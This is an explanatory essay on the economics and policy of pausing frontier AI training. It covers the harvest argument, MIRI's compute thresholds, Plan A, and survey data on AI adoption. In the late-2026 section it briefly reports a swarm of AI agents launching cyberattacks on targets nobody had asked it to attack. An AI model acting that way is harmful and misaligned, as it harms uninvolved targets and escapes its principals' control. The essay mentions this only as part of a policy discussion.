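# Existing AI models as a substitute for new ones during a pause on frontier training

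## The argument that existing models make a pause affordable

A pause on frontier AI training is a proposed halt to the very large computing runs that produce new, more capable AI models, while people keep using existing ones. One developer could pause alone, a government could impose a pause on its own companies, or many countries could agree on one. Advocates mostly want time for safety research and for writing rules. Since 2023, some have also argued that a pause would do little economic harm, because firms and governments have put to work only part of what current models can do and could keep gaining from them for years. Opponents reply that rivals would catch up, that better methods would weaken any limit on training, and that investors have funded AI companies in expectation of progress and would not keep funding them without it.

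### Training a model and using it

A language model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly, repeating this over trillions of fragments. A frontier training run, which aims at or near the highest general capability of its time, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers compare runs by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Cleo Nardo's forum post *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit* (2023) gives an estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

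The developer then post-trains the model on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or by rewarding it for completing tasks (reinforcement learning). After that, the parameters stay fixed until someone trains the model again. When a user sends a request, a data centre uses these parameters to compute the output, a step known as inference. Inference requires chips and electricity, but it doesn't depend on training the next model.

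A halt on training therefore does not switch off any existing product. A coding assistant that worked the day before a pause would work the day after, with the same parameters. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states explicitly that the institute's proposed pause would not affect systems already on the market. The pause could apply, for example, only to training runs above some total amount of computation, so that smaller jobs, including much post-training, could continue.

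Training and inference compete for chips. A pause might even help users, because chips no longer used for training can answer their requests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power and then shift some of it away from building better models. In the paper's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. These figures illustrate a disclosure form and don't measure any actual company.

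### From "AI summer" to the harvest

The farming image behind the economic argument comes from an off-the-cuff remark that a forum user called gwillen made in a private chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI could end human civilisation, posted it on Twitter with permission on 16 March 2023, within days of GPT-4's release. gwillen later wrote that the remark's success was a surprise.

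Six days after that tweet, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Most of the letter is about danger, but near the end it describes what everyone would have during the pause: "we can now enjoy an 'AI summer' in which we reap the rewards". The institute also said that it did not want to stop AI development in general, and urged labs to make current systems more accurate, reliable and safe. The promise is modest for a six-month pause, because few technologies spread through an economy so fast that half a year without a successor would matter much.

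Yudkowsky asked for much more in *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode of 30 March. He said that if it were up to him, AI would go "this far and no further", with no larger training runs, while people lived off the technology they had already developed. He did not limit this to six months, so people would have to rely on existing technology for a long time.

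Nardo collected these uses in *AI Summer Harvest* (2023), credited gwillen, and supplied the reasoning that the slogan lacked. Nardo argued that a lab gains nothing by scaling up models faster than the economy can turn them into products, just as a farmer gains nothing by sowing faster than the crop can be harvested. Nardo preferred "AI summer harvest" to "AI summer" because researchers already used the latter for boom years in AI, and recommended the harvest image as the main way to present the case for delay to policy-makers. Yet Nardo proposed slower growth rather than a pause, with training compute increasing by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 58 percent, a year. The follow-up post defended that target by positing an "adaptive limit", a maximum rate at which an economy can absorb new technology.

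### The premises and what each objection attacks

Applied to a full pause, the harvest argument has four steps.

1. Existing models hold large undeployed value, meaning benefit that they could deliver but do not yet, because people and organisations have not adopted them or built them into their work.
2. Releasing that value takes years.
3. Newer models would add little to what people get from AI in that time.
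4. So a pause costs little.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise. The loss from a pause is the difference between what people would have got from AI with continued training and what they get from existing models alone. The first two premises describe only what existing models provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing models yield benefits worth 100 this year and would yield 200 a year three years from now, as adoption spreads. If continued training would have raised that later figure to 210, people lose about 5 percent of that year's benefit by pausing. If it would have raised the figure to 300, they lose a third, even though the undeployed value of existing models is the same in both cases.

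Oddly, the first readers to object left all three premises alone. In the comments on *AI Summer Harvest* the main worry was an overhang: chips pile up during a freeze, so that when it ends hundreds or thousands of groups can train powerful systems where only a handful could before, and capability jumps. That objection attacks the step from the premises to the conclusion, because the cost arrives after the pause and takes the form of danger. So does another reader's fear that a pause with few visible effects would make cautious voices look as if they had cried wolf. There was also doubt about whether extra time would buy anything. Much older safety research had proved useless for modern systems, on this view, and nobody can study behaviour that appears only at larger scale without building models of that scale. This says nothing about cost. It would count against a pause that was free. (Someone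 answered that people should learn to train puppies before they try wolves.)

A few days later, several readers disputed the premises in comments on Nardo's follow-up post. They agreed that adoption takes years but denied that newer models add little in the meantime. One pointed out that a company adopting language models in 2024 will not go through GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 in order, but will start with the best one available. Another argued that GPT-4's effects would unfold over the same years as its predecessor's but be larger, and that nobody would have wasted money on adapting to the weaker tool first. Both are objections to premise 3, and they seem right to the extent that a new model can replace the old one with little other change.

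A critic disputed premise 2, that release takes years, and expected a stronger model to change daily life for many people within a month. The reply was that people who post on AI forums are a poor guide to everybody else. One reader rejected the whole framing, arguing that other countries would have built something like GPT-4 long before the end of the delay Nardo had in mind and would "surge ahead in power". This objection is again to the conclusion, which depends on the unstated assumption that everyone stops.

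Kelsey Piper's *The costs of caution* (2023) puts the case against premise 3 most starkly. About 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent. If AI could do the work of human scientists, the world could have hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers instead of tens of thousands, and a cure for cancer that might otherwise have come in 2200 could arrive within years. If so, the next models are steps toward something far more valuable than anything now in use, and a pause at the frontier would delay all of this progress. Some of Piper's readers thought she had overlooked bottlenecks. One noted that scientists designed the covid vaccine very quickly, but trials, manufacture and distribution took much longer. This example slightly supports the harvest argument, because it suggests that the benefits of even very capable AI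 would arrive slowly.

Piper nevertheless wanted AI development to slow down because she thought the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe was too high. Her position shows that someone can support a pause without believing that little would be lost. The harvest argument matters most for people who take the risks less seriously than she does and need to hear that they would give up little by being cautious.

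The harvest metaphor also hides a tension between premises 2 and 3. The longer it takes to harvest the benefits of existing models, the longer a pause could supposedly run without loss. But a longer pause also forgoes more generations of models, and it becomes harder to believe that together they would have added little. The argument is strong for a six-month pause but needs evidence for a five-year one.

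### Pausing and pacing in late 2026

People who run AI companies have since joined the dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because people would have learned little from the time. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying their risks would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He now regards current models as an endless source of insight into how alignment fails. He also worries that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he cites an incident in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked it to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger.

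Amodei (2026) proposes pacing, a slower rise in capability that "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the second reason conflicts with premise 3. The first concerns who else keeps training, and the third removes the motive for a pause regardless of what a pause would sacrifice.

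Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January, which resembles a very short pause by one developer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a modelled estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if other research continued. Lifland wants to go much further, with a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

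OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to push perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, below a common floor until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but prefer other methods. They report that Pachocki himself acknowledges the limit would not account for advances outside pretraining.

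Premise 1 has gained support from Thompson (2026), even though he rejects the doomsday reasoning behind calls to slow down. In *Frontier Overhangs*, he thinks that models have improved faster than people have learned to use them. He calls this gap a "capability overhang", which is close to undeployed value and is unrelated to stockpiled chips. Premise 3 has not gained similar support. Charlie Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much economic growth and capability the world would lose if frontier training stopped for one year, five years or longer while work on existing models continued. Guthmann had not seen great analysis of the question and offered no figure.

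### Whether society can bear the cost and whether a developer can

Guthmann's harvest argument addresses what society would lose in a pause, but not what an individual developer would lose. If a single company stops training, its customers can move to a rival's newer model, so society loses almost nothing and the company may lose its business. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute guessed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Amodei makes much the same argument about pacing, saying that if developers coordinate, they can take the time without giving up commercial advantage.

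A coordinated pause would remove the pressure from competitors but not from investors. In a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, the policy writer Anton Leicht concedes that existing data centres could probably keep AI running at its current level during a pause, but he doubts that the present financial and corporate structure would survive, because the market depends on continued building. Thompson thinks that slower progress would suit the leading labs because it would give them time to close the gap between what models can do and what customers do with them. The two views are compatible, because Thompson is discussing slower progress and Leicht is discussing a stop.

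Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic called for restraint while it was winning the race, after two profitable quarters and before a stock-market listing in which it was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A firm in the lead has the most to gain from rules that hold everyone in place. It has also made promises to investors that it may not be able to keep with today's models. If such a firm failed during a pause, its models' parameters would survive, but someone else would have to pay for the chips and electricity to run them.

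## What a pause would still allow people to do with existing models

Anyone designing a pause on frontier training must also decide whether fine-tuning counts as training, whether labs may release models they finished just before the pause, and whether anyone may build more data centres to run existing models. Depending on these decisions, two pauses that began with the same models could leave people with very different substitutes for new ones.

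### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has written the most detailed rules. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), has fifteen articles. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose technical body would track AI chips and check what they were used for.

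The treaty regulates training runs by their total computation. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at that upper limit costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were near the frontier in 2025, took four or five times the computation allowed by that limit, and GPT-4 took 28 times the limit, by Nardo's figure.

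The treaty would do more than freeze AI at its current level. Any new general-purpose model, even a replacement for an old one, would legally have to be much smaller than the best existing models. MIRI set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms keep making small training runs more powerful. It concedes that a limit set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table".

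Existing models above the limit stay legal. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 of them in mid-2025. Many have open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable.

The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or materials science, could continue. This partly answers Piper's worry about delayed cures, because companies could keep building specialised models for medicine, though not the general AI scientists that her argument mostly depends on.

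### Running the models

MIRI's proposal would allow inference, which means running existing models, but only where inspectors can tell it from training. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that only run one. An operator could therefore connect them with cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

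If a pause were badly prepared, that last rule could reduce the supply of inference in the first months, before users noticed the lack of new models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop ideal on-chip controls that would allow remote checks, although cruder versions might take only months. Until then, they rely on inspectors with physical access.

It is harder to police what people use the models for. People could get around a ban on AI research by having a model do the research. Scher and colleagues focus on preventing training and warn that controls on inference would be more invasive. They could leave most inference unrestricted because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. That judgement looks less certain now that Amodei, among others, thinks AI has begun to speed up its own development.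 The later a pause starts, the more capable the existing models will be, and the stronger the case for governments to monitor or restrict how people use them.

Countries outside the coalition might be able to do even less with existing models. The draft's commentary raises the option of barring them from renting AI chips remotely and from using members' models over the internet.

### Changing the models

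Post-training has its own, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Any training on a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so a lab could not resume pretraining a 2026 model for three months and argue that it was only using an old model.

The limit is generous for ordinary business purposes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A company could put roughly 17 billion fragments through a model with 100 billion parameters before it reached even 10²² FLOP, where reporting begins. An insurer that wants a model to follow its claims procedure needs a tiny fraction of that. Reinforcement learning uses up the allowance faster because the model has to attempt tasks many times to learn.

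Above 10²² FLOP, the developer has to give the technical body its training code and supervised access to all the training data. A bank might refuse to give such access to customer records. The developer can also use only methods on an approved list, which MIRI expects to exclude algorithms invented after the treaty takes effect.

Guthmann's thought experiment and MIRI's proposal both let people "fine-tune existing models", but Guthmann's is far more permissive. Guthmann imagines that the parameters of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra models become public, and that each team may use perhaps a hundredth of a model's original training compute every year to update it. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or fifty times MIRI's limit on a post-training run and five times its limit on training a new model from scratch.

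The limits also differ in that Guthmann's is an annual budget, whereas MIRI's applies to each run, with no stated rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A developer could ask to do several runs in succession, although inspectors could refuse any run that exceeded 10²² FLOP.

Enforcement looks weaker for post-training than for training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They find the two-year figure somewhat reassuring. But at the same speed, someone with an open-weight model and such a cluster, which costs half a million dollars, could exceed the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP after 73 days.

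### Scaffolds, smaller copies and models on the shelf

Much of what companies do with a model doesn't change its parameters. Guthmann would let people keep improving the interfaces through which other programs use a model, and the scaffolds, which are the software that gives it tools, memory and checks. They could also reorganise companies around the models and run data centres more efficiently.

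MIRI's position on improving existing models without retraining them is less clear. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change parameters. Yet its commentary on banned research lists advances in inference algorithms among the things a ban would need to cover. A scaffold for processing mortgage applications would plainly be allowed, but a general technique that made every old model much better at week-long projects might not be. Unfortunately, the rule is vaguest about such discoveries, which would do most to make up for the missing new models. MIRI wants the technical body to watch for new prompting methods with effects of that kind.

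The treaty also has no express rule about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers. The smaller model takes less computation to run, so the same chips can serve more people. Its training would be subject to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if it started from scratch, or 10²³ if it started from an existing model's parameters. The definitions don't settle whether the computation used to generate the large model's answers counts towards these limits. If it does, less is left for training the smaller model.

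The treaty also has no express rule about releasing models that a lab has already trained. MIRI would let people keep using models created before the agreement, and the natural reading is that the date of creation matters, not the date of release. On that reading, a lab could finish a model before the agreement and release it a year into the pause, giving customers what felt like a new frontier model without any new training.

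If a model had only been through pretraining when the pause began, the lab could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training per run, which might be too little to make it a good product. Labs that knew the start date in advance would therefore have a strong reason to rush to finish their runs before then.

### More chips

The treaty lets factories keep making AI chips if inspectors can track each one to a declared facility, and sales within the coalition would normally be approved. The United States and China could jointly cap annual production at a level that allowed for replacements and modest growth. So new data centres could open as long as inspectors had access to them.

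MIRI's draft restricts research on more efficient chip designs and on manufacturing advances, because more efficient chips would be easier to hide. As existing models spread through the economy, they would have to run on hardware that had stopped improving. If usage grew tenfold, companies would need about ten times the chips and electricity, apart from whatever they saved through better software and smaller models. MIRI accepts this drawback for the sake of verification, but it affects the use of existing models and would grow with adoption.

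### Plan A and the later pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), published in July, describes a scenario for what the forecasting group thinks governments should do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training models there and selling them to businesses, but the two countries control the pace by jointly raising a ceiling on capability that no model may exceed. The pause comes in the mid-2030s, when they stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted human experts.

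During the pause in Plan A, people would rely on models that already existed by then, which would be far stronger than today's. Plan A therefore offers little support for the claim that current models are enough, but it does show how many restrictions might apply to using very capable models.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes several of the plan's restrictions. The plan would ban further advanced open-weight models, and the models it released to the public would be deliberately bad at AI research. Fully private inference, in which the provider is guaranteed to keep no record of what users ask, would be capped at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. The cap for other inference would be 100 billion, a million times as high. The critic expects nearly all of business and politics to run on AI by then, and finds government access on that scale alarming as a form of surveillance.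 One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with a much larger share of private inference. These restrictions may therefore be more negotiable than the chip audits.

One episode in the scenario shows how a pause or slowdown can restrict everyday use of AI. In 2031, a Chinese company finds early signs of a method that would let a model learn on the job from small amounts of data. The method would be hugely valuable, because an AI accountant could learn a firm's habits as a new employee does. But regulators rely on testing models before people use them, and those tests would be of little use if a model could gain new abilities afterwards, so the American and Chinese presidents agree to ban the method.

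In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says companies could keep building data centres during a pause. But he wants those built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, so that nobody can restart the race with far more computing power than before. A hospital or tax office that had come to depend on these data centres would then lose its service during an international crisis. Kokotajlo also suggests a much milder rule that a government could adopt sooner, which would require AI companies to use 80 percent of their computing power for customers and 20 percent for research and development. That would slow the development of new models while increasing the supply of inference.

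### Why a data centre ban can miss training

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres in the United States. It would limit the total computing power available for training and inference, but not how that power is divided between them. This makes it different from a pause on frontier training, although people often group the two together.

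Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for training and research and 40 for its customers. Demand doubles to 80. Under a pause on training, the company can move 40 units from training and research to customers and serve everyone without constructing anything new. Under a construction ban alone it could do the same, but its competitors would still be training, and if it stopped, it would risk losing customers to a better model. It may well keep its 60 units on training and research and raise prices or ration access. New models would keep arriving, but fewer people would be able to use them.

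A construction ban would eventually hold back training, because developers have relied on ever larger clusters for their biggest runs. It might limit inference less than the example suggests if companies could put better chips into old buildings or serve American customers from abroad. Still, the ban would first affect whatever needs extra capacity, and using existing models across the economy needs a great deal of it. For someone who wants society to rely on existing models for a while, a construction ban alone would do nearly the opposite of what they want. It would make more sense combined with a limit on training.

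| Design | What remains available | What is lost or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Inference at inspected sites; post-training up to 10²³ FLOP per run; new models up to 10²⁴ FLOP; scaffolds for particular applications; more chips of existing designs; apparently, release of models finished earlier | New general-purpose models on the scale of the frontier; the largest post-training runs; new training algorithms; more efficient chips; any large cluster that inspectors cannot check |
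| Plan A | Business use of AI; new models under a rising ceiling until the mid-2030s, then use of the models that exist by then; new data centres at audited sites | Models above the ceiling; new advanced open-weight models; most private inference; public models that are good at AI research; in the scenario, models that learn on the job |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium | Anything that fits into existing data centres, including frontier training | New capacity to serve more users; in time, larger training runs |
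| Guthmann's thought experiment | Public parameters for frontier models; yearly updates with about a hundredth of the original training compute; new scaffolds, interfaces and workflows; more efficient use of data centres | New frontier models; updates beyond the yearly allowance |

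## How much of the value of existing models is still unused

Each of these designs would leave people with existing models. The worth of those models during a pause depends on how much more value people could get from them by starting to use them or by using them better. Nobody has measured this. Researchers have measured who uses AI at work, for how long and with what result, and the figures are low for a technology this capable. But low use supports the harvest argument only where firms are slow to change, not where the models can't do what firms need.

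### Who uses AI at work, and for how long

In the Census Bureau's latest biweekly survey of a nationally representative sample, 25.0 percent of American businesses used AI and 28.2 percent expected to use it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Use was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Longer comparisons are harder because the bureau changed its question, which used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods and services and now asks about any business function. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, shows use rising from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, then jumping to about 18 percent because of this change.

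The bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper on the winter of 2025–26, reports that weighting firms by employment raises the share using AI from 18 to 32 percent. Surveys of executives produce higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The use was often shallow. Executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

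Only 16 percent of American employees used AI at work every day in August 2026, while 32 percent used it at least a few times a week and 53 percent at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use reached 44 percent in technology and 29 percent in finance, but it was 17 percent or lower in seven of the ten industries. Gallup runs web surveys of a panel that it recruits by random sampling.

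Working hours are a better guide to unused value than numbers of users. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports estimates for May from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Although 45.2 percent of employed people used generative AI for their jobs, it accounted for only 6.3 percent of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of them. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of about 53 minutes per worker, with individual savings ranging from nothing to a whole day.

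*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of 38,375 American adults from the summer of 2026, reports that 9 percent of workers save eight or more hours a week and account for more than half of all the hours saved. If every worker saved as much as the average member of that group, the total would be more than five times as large. That figure almost certainly overstates the unused value. Savings rise steeply with education, income and seniority, which suggests that the heavy savers hold the jobs that suit AI best. A roofer, for example, couldn't save eight hours a week by using AI the way a data analyst does.

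### Gains that are missing from company accounts

Workers report productivity gains from AI that often don't show up in their employers' profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, in which 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent credited it with any effect on their organisation's profit before interest and tax. The latter share had barely changed in a year, although the share of organisations scaling AI beyond pilot projects rose from 38 to 44 percent. Only 6 percent of respondents both credited AI with at least 5 percent of profit and called its value significant.

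According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries and weighted them by each country's share of world output. The respondents gave their own estimates, which nobody checked against accounts. McKinsey also earns money by helping companies reorganise around AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap that reorganisation could close.

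Part of the explanation may be what people use AI for. Kemp found in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that writing and searching are the most common uses, while only 16 percent of users report each of coding and automation, which go with the highest productivity ratings. According to Gallup, only 14 percent of employees in organisations with AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. Writing an email faster does little for profit if the recipient still takes three days to approve the request.

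Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is much gloomier. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* puts the financial payoff to American companies outside technology at zero. Slok's evidence, summarised in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), is that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the other 493 in the S&P 500. Apollo has a financial interest in how markets value AI, which could bias its research. The comparison is also too coarse to prove that the payoff is zero. Changes in wages, energy prices and demand could easily hide a time saving of 2 percent, and companies may have passed gains on to customers.

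Slok adds that mainstream companies do not need the latest model and won't pay for it, which suggests that they would lose little from a pause. But he also suspects that they will struggle to profit from AI, because business depends mostly on judgement, which he thinks AI lacks. If he is right about that, existing models may hold much less unused value than the harvest argument requires.

Field studies avoid some of these problems because they compare similar workers with and without AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. The assistant ran on a GPT-3-generation model that predated ChatGPT. So a model that now looks primitive raised productivity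 once somebody had adapted it to a particular job, and many support desks have probably still not adapted one to theirs.

Measured gains have been smaller in general office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a six-month trial that gave randomly chosen employees at 66 firms an AI tool inside their email, meeting and writing software. By the second half of the trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no change in the amount or mix of work. One would expect this if people can save time on their own but can't redesign their jobs alone.

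A third trial gives reason to doubt self-reported time savings, and so most of the surveys above. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the research group METR, let 16 experienced programmers use AI on about half of 246 tasks, chosen at random, in software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

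### Why adoption takes years

Buying access to a model is usually the easy part. To get much use from it, an insurer has to connect it to claims records that may be spread across several old systems, decide which staff may show it which customers' data, and train people to spot its mistakes. The insurer must also decide who is responsible for errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. After a ruling like that, a cautious company pays someone to check its chatbot, which reduces the savings.

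Surveys suggest that many organisations have not got far in putting existing models to use. Only 26 percent of American employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for AI, according to Gallup. ITPro reports that the consultancy Accenture found companies install AI faster than they change their business processes, and often neglect the underlying IT systems. Tinkoff and colleagues found that a fifth of organisations limit their use of AI because of running costs.

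The same McKinsey survey has some evidence that reorganising work around AI increases the profits from it. Nearly three quarters of the companies with the largest profits from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around it, compared with a quarter of the rest. The high-profit group had only 92 respondents, though, and companies may redesign their work after AI has proved useful rather than before. McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan concludes that the limit on adoption is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

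Economists' favourite precedent for this unused value is the slow adoption of electric power in American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened a power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the decade after that.

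The delay came from the design of factories built for steam. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but had few other benefits. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on one storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This often required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap an old one that still ran.

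Factory electrification is the best historical evidence that the value of a technology can take decades to realise. But while owners reorganised their factories, electricity became cheaper as regional utilities grew, and motors improved. David's history therefore doesn't show how far factories would have got with the motors and prices of 1899, and a pause would raise the same question about existing AI models.

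*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, explains why productivity can look so poor in the early years of a new technology. Suppose a company with 100 employees moves five of them from serving customers to cleaning up its records so that a model can use them. Its sales fall by 5 percent. The usable records are a valuable asset, but they aren't counted as output, so measured productivity drops. Two years later the same 100 people produce 10 percent more than before, and the statistics now overstate the improvement because they omit the earlier investment. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. After adjusting for such hidden investment in computers and software, the three economists estimated that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level.

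If AI is following this path, large gains could still follow today's flat profits, even if the models never improve. But flat profits are also consistent with no gains at all, since a company that is investing wisely looks much like one that is wasting its money while the dip lasts.

### Nardo's adaptive limit

Nardo's 2023 case for slower AI growth rests on the adaptive limit mentioned earlier. The limit exists because an economy adjusts to a new technology through prices, contracts, hiring and investment, all of which take time. Technology that arrives faster than this brings no extra benefit, because people are still reorganising around the last version, but it brings extra harms, such as sudden unemployment and fraud. Nardo thought AI was already arriving too fast, since only about three months separated ChatGPT's original model, GPT-3.5, from the first public form of GPT-4.

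Nardo's "rough intuition" was that the limit is five to ten years for a shock the size of GPT-3.5, because degrees take three to six years, people change employers every five to ten, and badly adapted companies can survive about as long. If that is right, OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until some time between 2028 and 2033 and society would have had the same benefits. Nardo thought the bottleneck was how slowly firms replace workers, which a better chatbot would not change.

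The five-to-ten-year figure is believable, and electrification took longer. But it doesn't follow that GPT-4 would have added nothing in the meantime, since readers objected that adjustment periods overlap and late adopters skip old models. One reader compared late adopters to Europe and Japan, which rebuilt after the Second World War with more modern steel mills than America had.

Let a model's benefit in a given year be V × s, where V is its yearly value once everybody has adjusted to it and s is the share of that adjustment completed so far. A commenter defending the argument guessed that GPT-3.5 would eventually shift about 10 percent of labour between jobs and GPT-4 another 4 percent. Taking that as a crude guide to value, suppose V is 100 for GPT-3.5 and 140 for GPT-4, and adjustment takes eight years at a steady rate. After four years s is one half, so people with GPT-3.5 get 50 that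 year. If they could switch to GPT-4 without further adjustment, they would get 70. On that assumption, the better model is worth 40 percent more in every year, however slow adoption is.

Nardo's conclusion holds only if s falls back towards zero whenever a new model arrives. That doesn't happen with a drop-in upgrade, where a new model replaces an old one with little other change. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up letters can switch to a better one in an afternoon. An insurer that has arranged its staff and contracts around a model that drafts letters has more to do when a new model can settle claims by itself, because it has to rearrange them to get the extra value. Even then, it keeps its cleaned-up records and trained staff. So although the adaptive limit is a good reason to expect benefits to arrive slowly, it is a weak reason to think that better models wouldn't increase them.

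### Slow adoption or inadequate models

Everything so far has treated low use as a sign of unused value. This step in the harvest argument most needs testing, because low use can also mean that a company tried a model on its real work and found it inadequate. Some other companies may be holding off because they expect a better model soon.

In 2025, existing models had little unused value for freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 such projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the human's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Clients who kept hiring people for these jobs did so because the models of October 2025 were not good enough, rather than because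 they were slow to adopt AI. Several more years of staff training and tidier data would have done little for them.

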